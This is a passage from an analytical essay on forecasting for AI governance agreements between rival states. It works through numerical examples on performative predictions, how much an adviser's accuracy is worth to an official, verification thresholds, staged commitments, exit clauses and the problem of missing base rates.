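where α measures the forecast's influence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the truce has a 50% chance of collapsing and α is 0.6. An announcement that collapse is certain raises the chance to 80%, perhaps because both sides start preparing for it. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Announcing 100% gets 0.20, which is better, and so does announcing 0%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds that the problem is common. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never the one that matches the resulting probability.

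An analyst's remark to a journalist probably has little influence on Beijing, so α would be close to zero for most published forecasts of its behaviour. An official American estimate could have much more influence. A government that wants accurate advice about a rival therefore has some reason to keep the forecasts private until it has acted.

### What a forecast is worth to a decision-maker

A forecast is informative to an official if it can improve her decision. Suppose that signing an agreement is worth 10 if the rival complies and −20 if it cheats, that not signing is worth 0, and that rivals complied in 60% of similar cases. The expected value of signing is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so without more information she shouldn't sign. She should sign only if the chance of compliance is above two thirds.

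An adviser now predicts whether the rival will comply. He is right with probability a, whether the rival is going to comply or to cheat. If the official signs only when he predicts compliance, the expected value is

0.6 × a × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − a) × 20 = 14a − 8

This is above zero only if a is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. If the adviser is less accurate than that, she does better to ignore him and not sign.

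| Adviser's accuracy | Chance of compliance if he predicts it | Value of his advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 57% | 67% | 0 |
| 65% | 74% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 82% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 93% | 4.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 6 |

An adviser who is right 55% of the time beats chance and is still useless here.

The value of advice also depends on which mistakes the adviser makes. Suppose one adviser recognises 90% of the rivals who will comply but only 50% of those who will cheat. He is right 74% of the time, and his advice is worth 1.4. Another recognises 50% of the compliers and 90% of the cheats. She is right 66% of the time, but her advice is worth 2.2, because the loss from signing with a cheat is twice the gain from signing with a complier.

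How accurate an adviser must be to help an official also depends on what the official would do without advice. If 80% of rivals complied, she would sign without advice and expect to gain 4. An adviser would have to be right more than 67% of the time to improve on that, and even a perfect adviser would add only 4 to her expected gain.

Nobody can yet place real experts in this table, because the available records don't give their accuracy separately for states that later complied with an agreement and states that later cheated.

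### Agreements that need less accurate forecasts

An official who can't find a better adviser may be able to negotiate terms that reduce the loss from a wrong forecast. In the example, if the loss from cheating fell below 15, signing would be worthwhile on the 60% base rate alone.

Verification can reduce the loss, because it gives a state time to respond, and it can also deter cheating. In Gan's model, a country that expects its rival to comply has no reason to cheat if the chance of timely discovery is at least

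(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

Inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a violation, because a country that gets caught loses the benefits of the pause. If experts underestimated the rival's temptation, and successful cheating were worth 4.0 to it instead of 3.2, the formula would require a 50% chance of timely discovery. Negotiators who are unsure of the figure can aim for 50% from the start, so that they need only a rough upper limit on the temptation.

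At Gan's baseline price, monitoring with that margin, enough for a 50% chance of detecting cheating, would cost each country slightly more than it gains from cooperating, so the countries would have to find cheaper ways to inspect. The model also leaves out Coe and Vaynman's argument, which Gan cites, that the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. With a 32% chance of detection, a rival that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

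A forecast of compliance also goes out of date. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. As a result, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the period to nearly 32 months, while a two-month delay in responding to a violation shortens it to 11. These figures depend on assumed values, but the agreement's declining value gives negotiators a reason to schedule reviews and prepare a response in advance.

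Staged commitments let an official test the rival before risking much. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, discusses how reciprocity can lead to cooperation when states deal with each other repeatedly, and stresses the importance of being able to tell cooperation from defection. Suppose the parties start with a tenth of the agreement, so that the official gains 1 or loses 2 in the first stage. Half of the rivals that plan to cheat do so at once, and inspectors catch them. If the first stage passes without a violation, the chance that the rival is honest rises from 60% to 75%, enough to justify signing the rest. The whole plan has an expected value of 2.2, almost as much as following the advice of someone who is right 75% of the time.

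The plan fails if a dishonest rival waits to cheat until the stakes are high, because the official then learns nothing from its compliance in the first stage. This is a serious risk with AI, where the advantage from cheating may be largest near the end. Negotiators can reduce the risk by keeping the later stages small too.

Exit clauses limit how long a state stays exposed after a forecast fails. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. That notice period is fairly short compared with those in most of the 86 agreements in a dataset he cites. But the rival can use the same clause. Suppose the clause cuts the official's loss from 20 to 8 but lowers the chance of compliance from 60% to 50%. Signing is then worth 1, still better than refusing. If the chance of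 compliance fell to 40%, signing would be worth −0.8.

States may also disagree about whether an exit was legitimate, as they do about North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A fixed expiry date avoids that dispute, but Finke warns that AI developers who expect an agreement to expire could spend its last months preparing to race.

### The objection that AI agreements have no base rate

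This arithmetic needs a base rate, and a critic could object that nobody has one for an agreement that has never existed. The rate can also vary widely with the choice of comparison cases. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, which asked only about plausible candidates, 12% of the 25-year questions about nuclear proliferation ended with a new declared nuclear power. With all 200 or so countries included, the same events would have given a rate of about 1%. Past treaties may make compliance look too likely, because states tend to sign treaties they already expect to keep.

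An AI governance agreement as a whole has no precedent, but its parts often do. The United States and the Soviet Union limited strategic arms and agreed on ways to verify the limits. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted international inspections, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. An analyst can look up how often states admitted inspectors, respected a limit, and stayed in an agreement when they could have left.

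She then has to combine the parts, and people do this badly. Green and Armstrong cite research showing that when an outcome depends on several steps, people treat their best guesses about the early steps as certain.

The precedents will also fit imperfectly. A government that admits inspectors to a reactor may refuse to admit them to a data centre that holds its companies' secrets. Suppose the analyst can only put the chance of each of the three steps (admitting inspectors, respecting the limit and staying in) between 70% and 90%, given the ones before it. The chance of full compliance is then anywhere from 34% to 73%. The original agreement needed a 67% chance, which falls within that range, so the official can't tell whether to sign. But if verification and an exit clause cut the loss from cheating to 5, she needs only a 33% chance and can sign, because the whole range is above that.
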